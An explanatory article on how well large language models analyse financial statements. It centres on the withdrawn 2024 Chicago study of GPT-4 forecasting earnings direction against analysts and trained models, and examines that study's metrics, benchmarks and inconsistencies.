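# Large language models on financial analysis: the evidence from GPT-4 onwards, and how far it can be relied on

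## Financial statements, earnings forecasts and language models

Financial statement analysis means judging a company's health and prospects from its balance sheet, income statement and related reports. Analysts at banks, brokers and fund managers do this work, and much of what they produce is profit forecasts. Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, may also be able to do it. They learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets them answer questions and follow instructions. *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024), a University of Chicago study by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, found that GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, predicted the direction of companies' earnings better than professional analysts did.

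How far that finding can be relied on depends on what earnings are, how people forecast them and how researchers score the forecasts. The example of an invented company, Marlow Pumps, illustrates all three.

### What an analyst does with the accounts

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (assets) and what it owes (liabilities) on one day, and the difference belongs to the shareholders. An income statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), published by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares it to a staircase, with sales at the top, a type of cost subtracted at each step down, and profit at the bottom. Operating income is what remains after the costs of making the goods and running the business. Net income is what remains after interest and tax are also subtracted.

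Marlow has 10 million shares, and its last three years look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500m | $550m | $560m |
| Operating income | $50m | $60m | $50m |
| Net income | $35m | $42m | $35m |
| Operating margin | 10.0% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Net margin | 7.0% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Earnings per share | $3.50 | $4.20 | $3.50 |

The top three rows come from the income statement. Each margin is one kind of income divided by revenue. Earnings per share (EPS) is net income divided by the number of shares, so $35m over 10 million shares gives $3.50. Companies also report diluted EPS, which also counts the shares that would exist if holders of convertible securities exchanged them for stock.

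An analyst begins with the trends. Marlow's revenue grew by 10% in the second year and by less than 2% in the third. Its operating costs (revenue minus operating income) rose from $450m to $490m and then to $510m. In the third year, sales rose by $10m and costs by $20m, so operating income fell back to its first-year level. The ratios show the same decline, with operating margin falling from 10.9% in the second year to 8.9% in the third.

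Interpretation is harder. Suppose the balance sheet shows that Marlow's stock of unsold pumps grew from $80m to $110m during the third year. Customers may have stopped buying, in which case the company will have to cut prices, or it may be building up stock for a large order. Analysts cannot tell which from the two statements alone, so they use what they know of the industry, the competition and the wider economy before they forecast. Studies of LLMs mostly reduce the forecast to one question, which for Marlow is whether next year's EPS will be above or below $3.50.

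### Why the direction is hard to call

A small change in operating margin can reverse the answer. Marlow's net income was 70% of its operating income in each of the three years. If revenue stays at $560m and the operating margin rises by one percentage point, operating income rises by $5.6m, net income by $3.9m and EPS by 39 cents. Something like a delayed shipment or a pay settlement can move the margin by a tenth of a point in either direction, which changes EPS by about four cents.

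Researchers have known since the 1960s that annual earnings behave roughly like a random walk, in which yearly changes average zero and past changes don't help to predict future ones. The best forecast of next year's earnings is therefore this year's figure. For Marlow that is $3.50, exactly the dividing line, so the model doesn't predict whether earnings will rise or fall. More elaborate statistical models rarely forecast much better, according to the history in *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010). The random walk is only an approximation, since earnings rise somewhat more often than they fall.

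Analysts can forecast earnings more accurately than a random walk, which predicts that earnings will stay the same, but their advantage is smaller than one might expect given their access to news and to the company. In a 1982 study reviewed by Bradshaw and colleagues, the average error was 16.4% of actual earnings for analysts and 20.3% for the random walk. Bradshaw and colleagues' own tests covered horizons from one month to three years. Analysts were more accurate when the year-end was a few months away, though the difference was economically small, while the random walk was clearly more accurate for earnings three years ahead.

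### The consensus forecast

Several analysts usually follow a large company, and the consensus forecast is the median or mean of their forecasts for one period. The median and mean can imply opposite changes in earnings. If five analysts expect Marlow to earn $3.30, $3.40, $3.45, $3.60 and $4.10, the median of $3.45 implies a fall and the mean of $3.57 implies a rise. Kim and colleagues used the median of forecasts issued within a month of the previous year's results, and required at least three forecasts.

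A company can beat the consensus without raising its earnings. If the consensus is $3.45, Marlow could beat it with $3.48 and still have earned less than the year before. Companies beat the consensus most of the time. John Butters of FactSet found in *Earnings Insight* (2026) that 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported for the first quarter of 2026 beat the mean estimate, compared with a ten-year average of 76%. The margin by which they beat it varies. For the third quarter of 2026, companies were beating estimates by only 2.7%, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

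If consensus forecasts were neutral, about half of companies would beat them, but more than half do. This may be partly due to the relationship between analysts and the firms they cover. Managers can steer forecasts through the guidance they give, and they have some discretion over the earnings they report, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out. Analysts also face conflicting incentives. The consensus is therefore a convenient but slightly biased benchmark for language models.

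### GAAP earnings and street earnings

A company can also have more than one earnings figure. GAAP earnings follow generally accepted accounting principles, the official US rules. Street earnings leave out items that companies or analysts regard as one-off.

Suppose, for this comparison only, that Marlow's third-year costs include $10m for closing a plant, or $7m after tax. GAAP EPS is $3.50. An analyst who treats the closure as a one-off adds back the $7m and gets street EPS of $4.20. If Marlow then earns $3.90 a share in year four with no one-off items, GAAP EPS has risen and street EPS has fallen, so a forecast of "up" is right for GAAP EPS and wrong for street EPS.

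Real gaps can be much wider. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported GAAP EPS of $5.11 for the first quarter of 2026 against a consensus of $2.68, but its earnings included a net gain of $37.7bn, mainly from revaluing stakes in unlisted companies. In the same season, Nvidia reported adjusted EPS of $1.87, below its GAAP figure of $2.39. Adjusted EPS is more often the higher of the two. FactSet found that it was higher at 20 of the 24 companies in the Dow Jones index that published both figures for the last quarter of 2023. Supporters of adjusted earnings say they show the day-to-day business more accurately. Critics, Butters notes, reply that there is no standard definition and that companies tend to leave out bad news.

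*GAAP versus The Street* (Bradshaw and Sloan, 2002) documented a sharp increase over twenty years in how often, and by how much, GAAP and Street earnings differ. The two measures disagree less about the direction of annual earnings, where Kim and colleagues put agreement at about 90% of cases. Disagreement in one case in ten is still a lot when forecasters' accuracy differs by only a few percentage points.

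### How a language model produces an answer

A prompt is the text a user gives an LLM. For Marlow, it might consist of the two statements and a request to say whether EPS will rise or fall. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or short groups of digits. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of the likely ones to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the prompt asks for a verdict straight away, the model predicts it directly from the raw figures. A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to write out intermediate steps first, such as trends, then ratios, then what the ratios mean. The model then predicts the verdict from text that includes those steps.

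The model's abilities come from training in three stages. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (Dong, Stratopoulos and Wang, 2024) describes how the model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, then learns to follow instructions, and is then adjusted using human ratings of its answers. The date after which the collection contains little or nothing is the model's knowledge cutoff. The review gives this as September 2021 for the original GPT-4 and April 2023 for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. If Marlow were a real company and had published its year-four results in February 2023, GPT-4 Turbo's training data could have included them, but the original GPT-4's could not. A model that can search the web may find facts from after its cutoff.

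People expected language models to be bad with accounts because of evidence going back to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit sums and differences, and about a tenth of five-digit ones. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), GPT-3 had learned arithmetic from text, in which some numbers appear often and most never do, and it was more accurate with the numbers that appeared more often.

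Tokens make arithmetic even harder for models because they split numbers without regard to place value. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reads digits in groups of three from the left, so 1234 becomes "123" and "4" while 567 stays whole. To add the two, the model has to line up "4" with the last digit of "567". In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of that generation to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or carrying wrongly. GPT-5 did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) distinguishes misjudging the value of a written number, as when a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9, from carrying out a procedure wrongly on numbers the model has read correctly.

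Marlow's three-digit figures are short enough to add safely, but margins and EPS need division. In the tests in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models that answered without a long written calculation did very well at addition and very poorly at multiplication and division. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one calculation. Letting the model write and run a short program takes less computation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer addition errors that way, and Bie and colleagues traced the remaining ones to cases where it did not use the program or copied the result wrongly. The old doubt about numbers therefore now applies mainly to models that work without tools or long reasoning, as GPT-4 did in the Chicago study.

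### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, answers Marlow's question for 100 companies.

| | Earnings rose | Earnings fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "rise" | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| Forecast "fall" | 21 | 26 | 47 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that got the direction right, here 34 + 26 out of 100, or 60%. It means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs anyway. Earnings rose at 55 of the 100 companies, so forecasting a rise every time would score 55%. Earnings rose in 55.5% of the 150,678 company-years that Kim and colleagues studied.

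Precision and recall are calculated for one of the two answers, here "rise". Precision (P) is the share of forecast rises that happened (34 of 53, or 64%). Recall (R) is the share of actual rises that the forecaster caught (34 of 55, or 62%). The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 63%. F1 is low when either one is low, for example when a forecaster says "rise" only in a few obvious cases and so has high precision but low recall.

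F1 ignores correctly forecast falls in earnings, so it rewards optimism whenever rises are common. Someone who always forecasts a rise has a precision of 55% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 71%, eight points more than the forecaster in the table who did the analysis. Comparing accuracy with the base rate is the safer first check. None of these measures uses the forecaster's stated confidence, so a separate measure, calibration, is needed to show whether answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

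### Four tasks under one name

"Financial analysis" covers several tasks, and an LLM's success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of LLMs in financial prediction and trading, sorts their uses into seven groups, from judging the tone of news to checking compliance. Most of the evidence can be divided into four tasks.

Answering from a filing means finding something the document states, such as Marlow's operating income in year two, and anyone can check the answer against the page. Computing means deriving something the document implies, such as the 8.9% margin. There is still one right answer, but the model has to pick the correct inputs and calculate correctly. Forecasting is different because nobody knows the answer yet. Even a model that read every figure correctly and made no arithmetic errors would have to contend with the random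 walk in earnings. A model that misreads a figure may still predict the direction correctly by luck.

Choosing investments also requires considering the share price. Suppose Marlow's shares cost $42, twelve times its earnings, and the consensus forecast for next year's earnings is $3.80 a share. Marlow then earns $3.60. The forecast "above $3.50" was right, but anyone who bought the shares because of it has probably lost money, since the price already reflected the expected $3.80. Butters found that in the first quarter of 2026, shares of S&P 500 companies that missed the consensus fell by an average of 4.6% in the days around the announcement. A test of investment skill therefore has to measure returns. Fu asks for results after trading costs, comparison with simple rules, and measures such as the Sharpe ratio, which weighs the return against how much it varies.

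## The 2024 study in which GPT-4 outpredicted analysts

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 more than 150,000 sets of real company accounts and asked whether each company's EPS would be higher or lower the next year. For companies that analysts follow, GPT-4 predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, against 53% for the analysts' consensus. The study first appeared in May 2024. In February 2025 the three researchers withdrew it for review, after one of them tried to replicate the analyses and found inconsistencies. The figures below come from the November 2024 version, the last before the withdrawal.

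### The accounts

The accounts came from Compustat, a commercial database of company financials, and covered the fiscal years 1968 to 2021. Kim and colleagues kept companies whose year ends on 31 December, whose assets exceeded $1m and whose shares cost more than $1, and they dropped any balance sheet that did not balance. That left 150,678 company-years from 15,401 companies. Analysts' forecasts came from a second database, I/B/E/S, which they used from 1983 on. Only 39,533 company-years had the required three forecasts, so the comparison with analysts covers about a quarter of the sample. These companies were larger than the rest and had steadier earnings.

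For each company-year, Kim and colleagues rebuilt a balance sheet with two years of figures and an income statement with three, using the same layout for every company. They removed the company's name and replaced the dates with relative ones, so Marlow's three columns would read t−2, t−1 and t. This anonymity was their main defence against memorisation, since a model that recognised a company might reproduce its earnings for the following year from its training data. They supplied no text, so the model lacked the footnotes, management commentary and industry information that a human analyst would have had.

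GPT-4 received one company's statements at a time and had no solved examples to learn from. The researchers also did not fine-tune it, meaning that they gave it no extra training on financial analysis. Some press reports got this wrong, including *Study* (Steinhardt, 2024), a news item for New York's society of certified accountants, which described the model as fine-tuned for the task.

### The prompt, step by step

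Kim and colleagues tried two prompts. The simple one supplied the two statements and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to act as a financial analyst and work through four steps modelled on how human analysts read accounts. They describe these steps but do not print the exact wording, so anyone repeating the experiment has to write their own prompt.

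The model first describes notable changes in the statements. For Marlow, it might write that revenue grew by 1.8%, operating income fell by 16.7%, and the stock of unsold pumps grew by 37.5%.

The prompt next asks the model to calculate ratios of its choice, stating each formula first. So it would write that operating margin is operating income divided by revenue, then that $50m over $560m is 8.9%, down from 10.9%. It might add that revenue was 6.9 times the stock of pumps in year two and 5.1 times in year three. Across the study, GPT-4 referred to operating margin more than to any other ratio. It also often calculated how quickly companies turned over their assets and stock, and whether their short-term assets covered their short-term debts.

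In the third step, the model interprets the ratios in economic terms. Marlow's costs are growing faster than its sales and its pumps are taking longer to sell, which suggests weak demand or pressure on prices. The model cannot check whether Marlow is building up stock for a large order instead, because the order book is not in the accounts.

Finally, the model uses this analysis to forecast whether earnings will increase or decrease. It also gives a paragraph of reasons, the expected size of the change (small, moderate or large) and a confidence score from zero (a pure guess) to one. For Marlow, the answer might be a moderate decrease with a confidence of 0.7. In the one real output that Kim and colleagues publish, GPT-4 predicted a moderate increase, also at 0.7, and earnings did rise. Forecasts of large changes were right slightly more often than forecasts of small ones (62.0% against 60.2%),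 and accuracy was also somewhat higher where the model gave higher confidence.

The study used gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo and the newest GPT model at the time of the experiment. The researchers set its temperature to zero, which makes it nearly always choose the most likely next token, so the same accounts should produce much the same answer each time. They also recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, as a second measure of confidence.

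### Accuracy against the analysts

The simplest forecasting method in the comparison was a naive rule that last year's change will repeat. Marlow's EPS fell in year three, so the rule predicts another fall. Kim and colleagues scored both the analysts' consensus from the month after the results and forecasts that analysts issued later in the year.

| Forecaster (39,533 company-years) | Accuracy | F1 |
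|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Analysts, first month | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Analysts, up to three months | 56.0% | 55.3% |
| Analysts, four to six months | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.4% | 60.9% |

The naive rule did slightly worse than a coin toss, because earnings reversed direction slightly more often than they repeated the previous year's change. Analysts in the first month did slightly better than the rule. GPT-4 with the longer prompt beat those analysts by 7.6 percentage points, or about 3,000 more correct predictions across the sample. Analysts who forecast later in the year were more accurate, because they had seen one or two quarterly reports from the year they were forecasting, but they still did worse than GPT-4. So did the best analysts, the fifth with the smallest average errors in the previous year,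 who scored 56.8% in the first month. It is unclear how much it means to beat any of these groups, since forecasting a rise for every company in the sample would have scored 56.3%.

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 did no better than the analysts. It gained eight points on the same accounts when the prompt told it to work through the steps. Kim and colleagues don't know which instructions produced the gain, and they suggest that later researchers vary the parts of the prompt one at a time. Without such tests, we can't rule out that the formulas matter a great deal and the role of analyst doesn't matter, or that any prompt that made the model write at length would have done nearly as well.

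### Accuracy against trained models

Beating analysts is a modest test if analysts are biased, so Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-4, on the full sample, with two statistical models built for the task. One was a logistic regression, which gives each accounting variable a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that earnings will rise. It started from 59 variables, such as ratios and growth rates, that Ou and Penman had used for the same purpose in 1989. The other was a neural network, which passes the same variables through layers of simple units and can therefore pick up combinations, for example that growing inventory is a bad sign when margins are falling but harmless when they are rising. They trained both models on five years of data, tested them on the following year, then moved the window forward a year and repeated.

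| Forecaster (150,678 company-years) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 57.2% |
| Neural network, 59 variables | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| Neural network, same statement items as GPT-4 | 60.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.3% | 63.5% |

The difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and the neural network was not statistically significant. The network had been trained on thousands of companies and their next-year earnings, while GPT-4 was given no labelled examples in the experiment, which makes the tie more impressive than the win over the analysts. A third kind of trained model, which works by splitting companies into ever smaller groups, was 58.9% accurate. Such similar results from such different methods may mean that two anonymised financial statements contain only about this much information on the direction of earnings, at least for a forecaster working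 alone.

GPT-4's annual accuracy also varied widely, from 73.0% in 1972 to 48.9% in 2009. It dropped sharply in 1974, in 2008 and 2009, and in 2020, when an oil shock, a financial crisis and a pandemic upset earnings in ways that no one could have predicted from earlier balance sheets. Apart from these swings, accuracy fell by about a tenth of a percentage point a year, or 5.4 points over the 54 years. The neural network's accuracy declined at much the same rate. Kim and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone have become a poorer guide to future earnings, which would make the missing text and context matter more now than they did in the 1970s.

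### Where the model and the analysts differed

GPT-4's forecasts and the analysts' each contained information that the other lacked. Kim and colleagues ran regressions to estimate how much more often earnings rose after a forecast of "rise" than after a forecast of "fall", comparing companies in the same year and industry. The difference was 18 percentage points for GPT-4's forecasts alone and 7 points for the analysts' first-month forecasts alone. With both in the same regression, which holds the other forecast constant, the differences were 17 points for GPT-4 and 11 for the analysts. Together, the forecasts explained only about 9% of the variation in outcomes.

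GPT-4 and the analysts both made more mistakes with small companies, loss-making companies and companies with volatile earnings, but the increase was larger for GPT-4. A loss raised its error rate by 19 percentage points and the analysts' by 14, and small size raised its error rate by about twice as much as theirs. This is probably because the analysts knew more about each company's circumstances. Suppose Marlow made a loss because a flood closed its factory, and the insurer has already agreed to pay. Its analysts would know that and expect a recovery, while GPT-4 would have the loss in its data but not the cause.

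Whether GPT-4 or the analysts had the advantage depended on how far off the analysts' forecasts were likely to be. Kim and colleagues estimated this from each company's characteristics, then compared the quarter of companies with the smallest predictable errors with the quarter with the largest. Where the errors were smallest, a forecast of "rise" made a difference of 7.5 points if it came from GPT-4 and 17.5 if it came from analysts. Where they were largest, the figures were 34 points for GPT-4 and 9 for analysts. They found the same pattern when they compared companies whose analysts agreed and companies whose analysts' forecasts were far apart.

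These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. The first test counts how often analysts get the direction of earnings wrong, and the second sorts companies by how far analysts miss the amount. Size, losses and volatility can therefore help predict analysts' errors in the second test, even though they affected GPT-4's accuracy more than analysts' in the first. Analysts who expect a struggling company to go from a loss of $2 a share to a profit of $1 may be much too optimistic and still be right that earnings will rise.

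GPT-4 did relatively well where the neural network was weak. In the full sample, a loss raised the network's error rate by 18 points and GPT-4's by 13, and the network's accuracy also fell further for small companies. Kim and colleagues attribute this to training. They argue that a network trained only on accounts copes badly with patterns that are rare in its data, whereas a language model has read about many unusual businesses and can apply general ideas about them. This is plausible, but the regressions show only where GPT-4 did better, not why.

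### GPT-3.5 and Gemini

To see whether the result depended on one model, the researchers repeated the experiment on a random fifth of the sample, 30,135 company-years, with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 scored 61.1% on these cases, Gemini 59.2% and GPT-3.5 52.3%. The detailed prompt that raised GPT-4's score by eight points left GPT-3.5 at about the level GPT-4 had reached with the simple prompt, so the prompt's steps help only a model that can carry them out.

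GPT-4 and Gemini gave opposite forecasts in 6% of cases. Such frequent agreement between models from rival companies suggests that both used the same features of the accounts, most likely the standard ratios taught in finance textbooks. The models were probably also trained on many of the same texts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that the forecasts are sound.

### What the written analysis contributed

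Kim and colleagues investigated why GPT-4's forecasts were accurate. They tested whether the model could identify the companies from their figures, and concluded that it could not and that its accuracy did not come from memory. The other explanation they considered was the analysis GPT-4 wrote before making each forecast. If that analysis held real insight, a separate forecaster given only the text, without the accounts or GPT-4's verdict as separate inputs, should also be able to predict earnings.

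They built one in two stages. First they passed each of GPT-4's written analyses through BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which turned the text into a list of 768 numbers representing its content. Then they trained a new neural network to predict from those numbers whether earnings would rise, again on rolling five-year windows. For Marlow, this network's input would be a numerical summary of a passage about shrinking margins and slow-moving pumps, rather than table entries such as the $560m of revenue.

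| Network's input | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement figures only | 60.1% | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4's text only | 59.0% | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| Text without the trend analysis | 57.1% | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| Text without the ratio analysis | 55.7% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Text without the final rationale | 58.9% | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| Text and statement figures | 63.2% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The last column shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher probability of an earnings increase to a randomly chosen company whose earnings rose than to one whose earnings fell. Random guessing would score 50%. The text was the better input by AUC, but the statement figures gave accuracy about one percentage point higher.

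In the middle rows, removing the ratio analysis from the text lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removing the trends lowered it by 1.8, while removing the closing rationale barely changed it. The rationale reads most like an analyst's argument, but it added little beyond the calculations and their interpretation, so its persuasiveness is a poor reason to trust the forecast.

The network given both GPT-4's text and the figures reached 63.2% accuracy, higher than any other forecaster on the full sample. This is the study's best evidence that GPT-4 added something, because its text came only from the same two statements and what it had learned in training. It may have added general business knowledge, as Kim and colleagues believe. It may also have arranged the same numbers more conveniently, with the useful ratios already worked out, or drawn on some memory that their tests missed.

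The study also reports a 94% correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and those of the network given its text, and presents this as a sign that GPT-4 based its forecasts on the text. The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote its rationale to justify its forecast, and a reader of the whole text could often infer the forecast from the tone. The result for the text without the rationale is harder to explain this way, although a model leaning towards "decrease" may already describe the trends in gloomier terms.

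### The case for an analyst rather than an assistant

Before this study, people mostly thought of language models as support tools that could summarise a report or find a figure in it. Kim and colleagues gave three reasons to expect GPT-4 to fail at anything more. Analysing accounts is open-ended and calls for judgement, whereas machines usually do best on narrow, well-defined tasks. Language models learn from words and had a poor record with numbers. They also lack a human analyst's knowledge of a company, its industry and its politics. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Li, Tu and Zhou, which found GPT worse than analysts at predicting earnings from companies' press releases.

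"Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models" argues that GPT-4 succeeded despite a disadvantage. Using two anonymous tables and no news, it outpredicted professionals who had the same tables and everything else they knew about the company. Without training in forecasting earnings, it matched a neural network built only for that task. Its forecasts added information to those of both the analysts and the network, so it was not just imitating either. Its written analysis also predicted earnings on its own, and stock portfolios built on its forecasts earned high returns in a backtest. On this view, a system that interprets evidence and reaches better judgements than analysts is doing the analyst's job. Because the model is general and cheap to use, it could also provide this analysis to small investors who cannot afford professional research.

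In October 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev published *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*, a policy brief for the European finance research network SUERF. They suggested that LLMs "may take a central role in decision-making".

Some of the study's own results weaken the larger claim. Analysts' forecasts still added information after GPT-4's were in the regression, and analysts did better than GPT-4 on loss-making companies, so a fund that dismissed its analysts would lose useful information. The task was also only one part of an analyst's work. GPT-4 did not forecast an amount of earnings, value a share or question a manager, and it was wrong about four companies in ten. If its numbers hold, the study supports the claim that a general model can predict the direction of earnings from standard accounts as well as a purpose-built one. That was surprising in 2024, when doubts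 about language models' ability with numbers were still fresh. Kim and colleagues urged caution in interpreting the result and left the wider effects on financial decisions to later research.

### The withdrawal

The study appeared on SSRN, a site for working papers, in May 2024 and on the preprint server arXiv that July. Kim and colleagues revised it in November. On 20 February 2025 Nikolaev withdrew it from arXiv. According to the withdrawal notice, a co-author trying to replicate past analyses from the paper had found inconsistencies in the data and analyses, and the withdrawal was temporary while the three reviewed their findings. The policy brief, which SUERF's page still credits to Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, was also "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request, and a notice on the page says it will probably return.

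The notice gives no details, so it is unclear whether the inconsistencies affect the main comparison or a minor table. However, simple arithmetic shows that a few figures in the November version are inconsistent with each other.

The study's results for the neural network seem inconsistent. In the appendix, GPT-4 is more accurate than the network in each of the 54 years, usually by at least half a percentage point. Yet over all years together, the network with 59 variables is slightly more accurate, at 60.45% against GPT-4's 60.31%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the yearly accuracies, so both results cannot be right if they refer to the same companies and the same network. The network that used only statement items is less accurate than GPT-4 overall, but by just 0.19 percentage points, a smaller gap than in 51 of the 54 years.

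Another oddity concerns the F1 score in the comparison with analysts. Per 100 companies, GPT-4 forecast that earnings would rise at 55.5, they actually rose at 56.3, and GPT-4 was wrong about 39.65. By the formula that Kim and colleagues use, F1 is one minus the ratio of errors to the sum of forecast and actual rises (1 − 39.65/111.8), or 64.5%, but they report 60.9%. If this is a mistake, it understates GPT-4's performance. Both oddities could come from mislabelled tables or from an averaging method that they do not describe, and the notice does not connect either with the withdrawal.

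In October 2025, the same three researchers withdrew an earlier paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), because a co-author's independent attempt to replicate the key results did not support the findings. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents explained stock market reactions better than the originals did. That replication attempt concerns only the summaries paper. For the earnings study, the researchers have announced a review but no outcome, and going by the arXiv notice, the GPT-4 result has been neither confirmed nor permanently retracted.

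As of early December 2026, no corrected version or journal publication of the earnings study appears to exist. Other researchers continue to cite it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (August 2026) lists it as a 2024 working paper, eighteen months after the study was withdrawn.

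## What it means to beat an analyst

GPT-4's score of 60% against the analysts' 53% could mean less than it appears to, even if it is replicated, because analysts forecast an amount, usually of street earnings, and revise it during the year rather than publishing a prediction of "rise" or "fall". Kim and colleagues had to convert these changing forecasts into one such prediction per company to compare them with GPT-4's. The method of conversion affects the analysts' score, and researchers who set up the comparison differently found that the analysts won easily.

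### Always answering "rise"

The simplest benchmark is to always answer "rise" without looking at the accounts. On the company-years with analysts' forecasts, this rule is 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the first-month analysts and about four points less accurate than GPT-4. GPT-4's lead over the rule is about 1,600 correct forecasts, roughly half its lead over the analysts.

The rule of always predicting an earnings increase has a higher F1 score than every forecaster in the study. It scores 71.4% on the full sample, where the base rate is 55.5% (2 × 0.555 / (0.555 + 1)), and 72.0% on the analyst sample. The study's most accurate forecaster, a network given both GPT-4's text and the accounts, scored 66.3%. Kim and colleagues do not report scores for this rule; these are calculated from their published base rates.

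The comparison holds only if the study calculated F1 in the same way. The F1 formula is equivalent to 2PR/(P + R), but some researchers instead average the F1 for rises with the F1 for falls, which would give the always-rise rule a very low score. GPT-4's result on the full sample shows that this study used the formula. The model forecast a rise at 53.0% of companies and was wrong about 39.7% of all companies. From these figures the formula gives 63.4%, almost exactly the published figure, whereas averaging would have given about 60%.

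The same published figures (accuracy, base rate and the share of companies for which each forecaster predicted a rise) are enough to calculate how many rises and falls each forecaster predicted correctly.

| Forecaster (analyst sample) | Accuracy | Rises caught | Falls caught | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "rise" | 56.3% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Analysts, first month | 52.7% | 54% | 51% | 53% |
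| Analysts, four to six months | 56.7% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.4% | 64% | 56% | 60% |

The always-rise rule cannot tell one company from another, so it scores 50% in the last column, the same as random guessing would average. GPT-4's advantage over the analysts is therefore more than a side effect of the base rate. But the analysts were a weak benchmark. When their first-month consensus pointed to a fall, earnings still rose 54% of the time, so anyone who cared only about direction would have done better to predict a rise. GPT-4's forecasts of a fall were right 55% of the time.

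### Street forecasts and GAAP results

The analysts might look worse than they are partly because Kim and colleagues judged them on a different kind of earnings from the one they forecast. The study recorded a "rise" if the median forecast was above the previous year's street EPS, then checked that prediction against the change in GAAP EPS.

Marlow's plant closure shows what can go wrong. If the consensus for year four had been exactly the $3.90 that Marlow earned, the study would still have marked it wrong. It would record the forecast as a "fall", because $3.90 is below the previous year's street figure of $4.20, but count the actual result as a rise, because $3.90 is above the previous year's GAAP figure of $3.50. GPT-4 would not have this problem, because its input and its target both follow GAAP.

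In a footnote, Kim and colleagues defend scoring the analysts against GAAP earnings. The analysts did slightly worse when scored against street earnings. When the researchers dropped the 12% or so of cases in which GAAP and street earnings moved in opposite directions, the analysts scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 60.2%. When they kept only companies whose two measures had always moved together, about 42% of the sample, the scores were 53.3% and 60.5%. The mismatch between the two measures therefore explains very little of GPT-4's lead.

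This is puzzling because it means that analysts predicted the direction of street earnings, the measure they forecast, little better than a coin toss. They also expected a rise at only 51.8% of companies, when earnings rose at 56.3%. That is surprising too, since forecasts made early in the year are usually too high. Annual earnings may be that hard to predict. Another possibility is that some forecasts and past earnings in the data are not comparable. If Marlow split each share into two, a forecast of $1.90 per new share would be equivalent to $3.80 per old share, but a researcher who compared it with last year's $3.50 would record a fall. Errors like this push accuracy towards 50%. There is no published evidence that they occurred in this study, but it was withdrawn over unspecified inconsistencies, so they could have.

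### When the analysts made their forecasts

The analysts' accuracy rose from 53% to 56% and then 57% as the year went on and quarterly reports came out. Kim and colleagues treat the first month as the main comparison because GPT-4 saw only the annual accounts.

Comparing GPT-4 with analysts' early forecasts is the right way to test who reads a set of accounts better. But an investor deciding in August already has the August consensus, so the fair question is whether GPT-4 improves on it. Against the latest forecasts, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.7. The remaining lead comes entirely from predicting rises in earnings, because by then the analysts were catching falls as often as GPT-4 was. The study did not give GPT-4 the quarterly reports, so it is unclear how much newer information would have improved its predictions too.

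Direction is a crude summary of any forecast. Suppose Marlow earned $3.50 per share last year and earns $3.55 this year. An analyst who forecast $3.45 got the direction wrong but missed by only ten cents, while one who forecast $5.00 got the direction right but missed by $1.45. The first forecast is much more useful to investors valuing the share, because they need the amount.

### A contest that the analysts won

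*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, by Li, Shen, Tu and Zhou, tested GPT-4 on the amount as well as the direction. It is a later version of the 2023 study that Kim and colleagues cited as a reason to expect GPT-4 to fail. The sample was 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 companies, published before and after April 2023, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4 Turbo. It therefore included outcomes that the model could not have seen in training.

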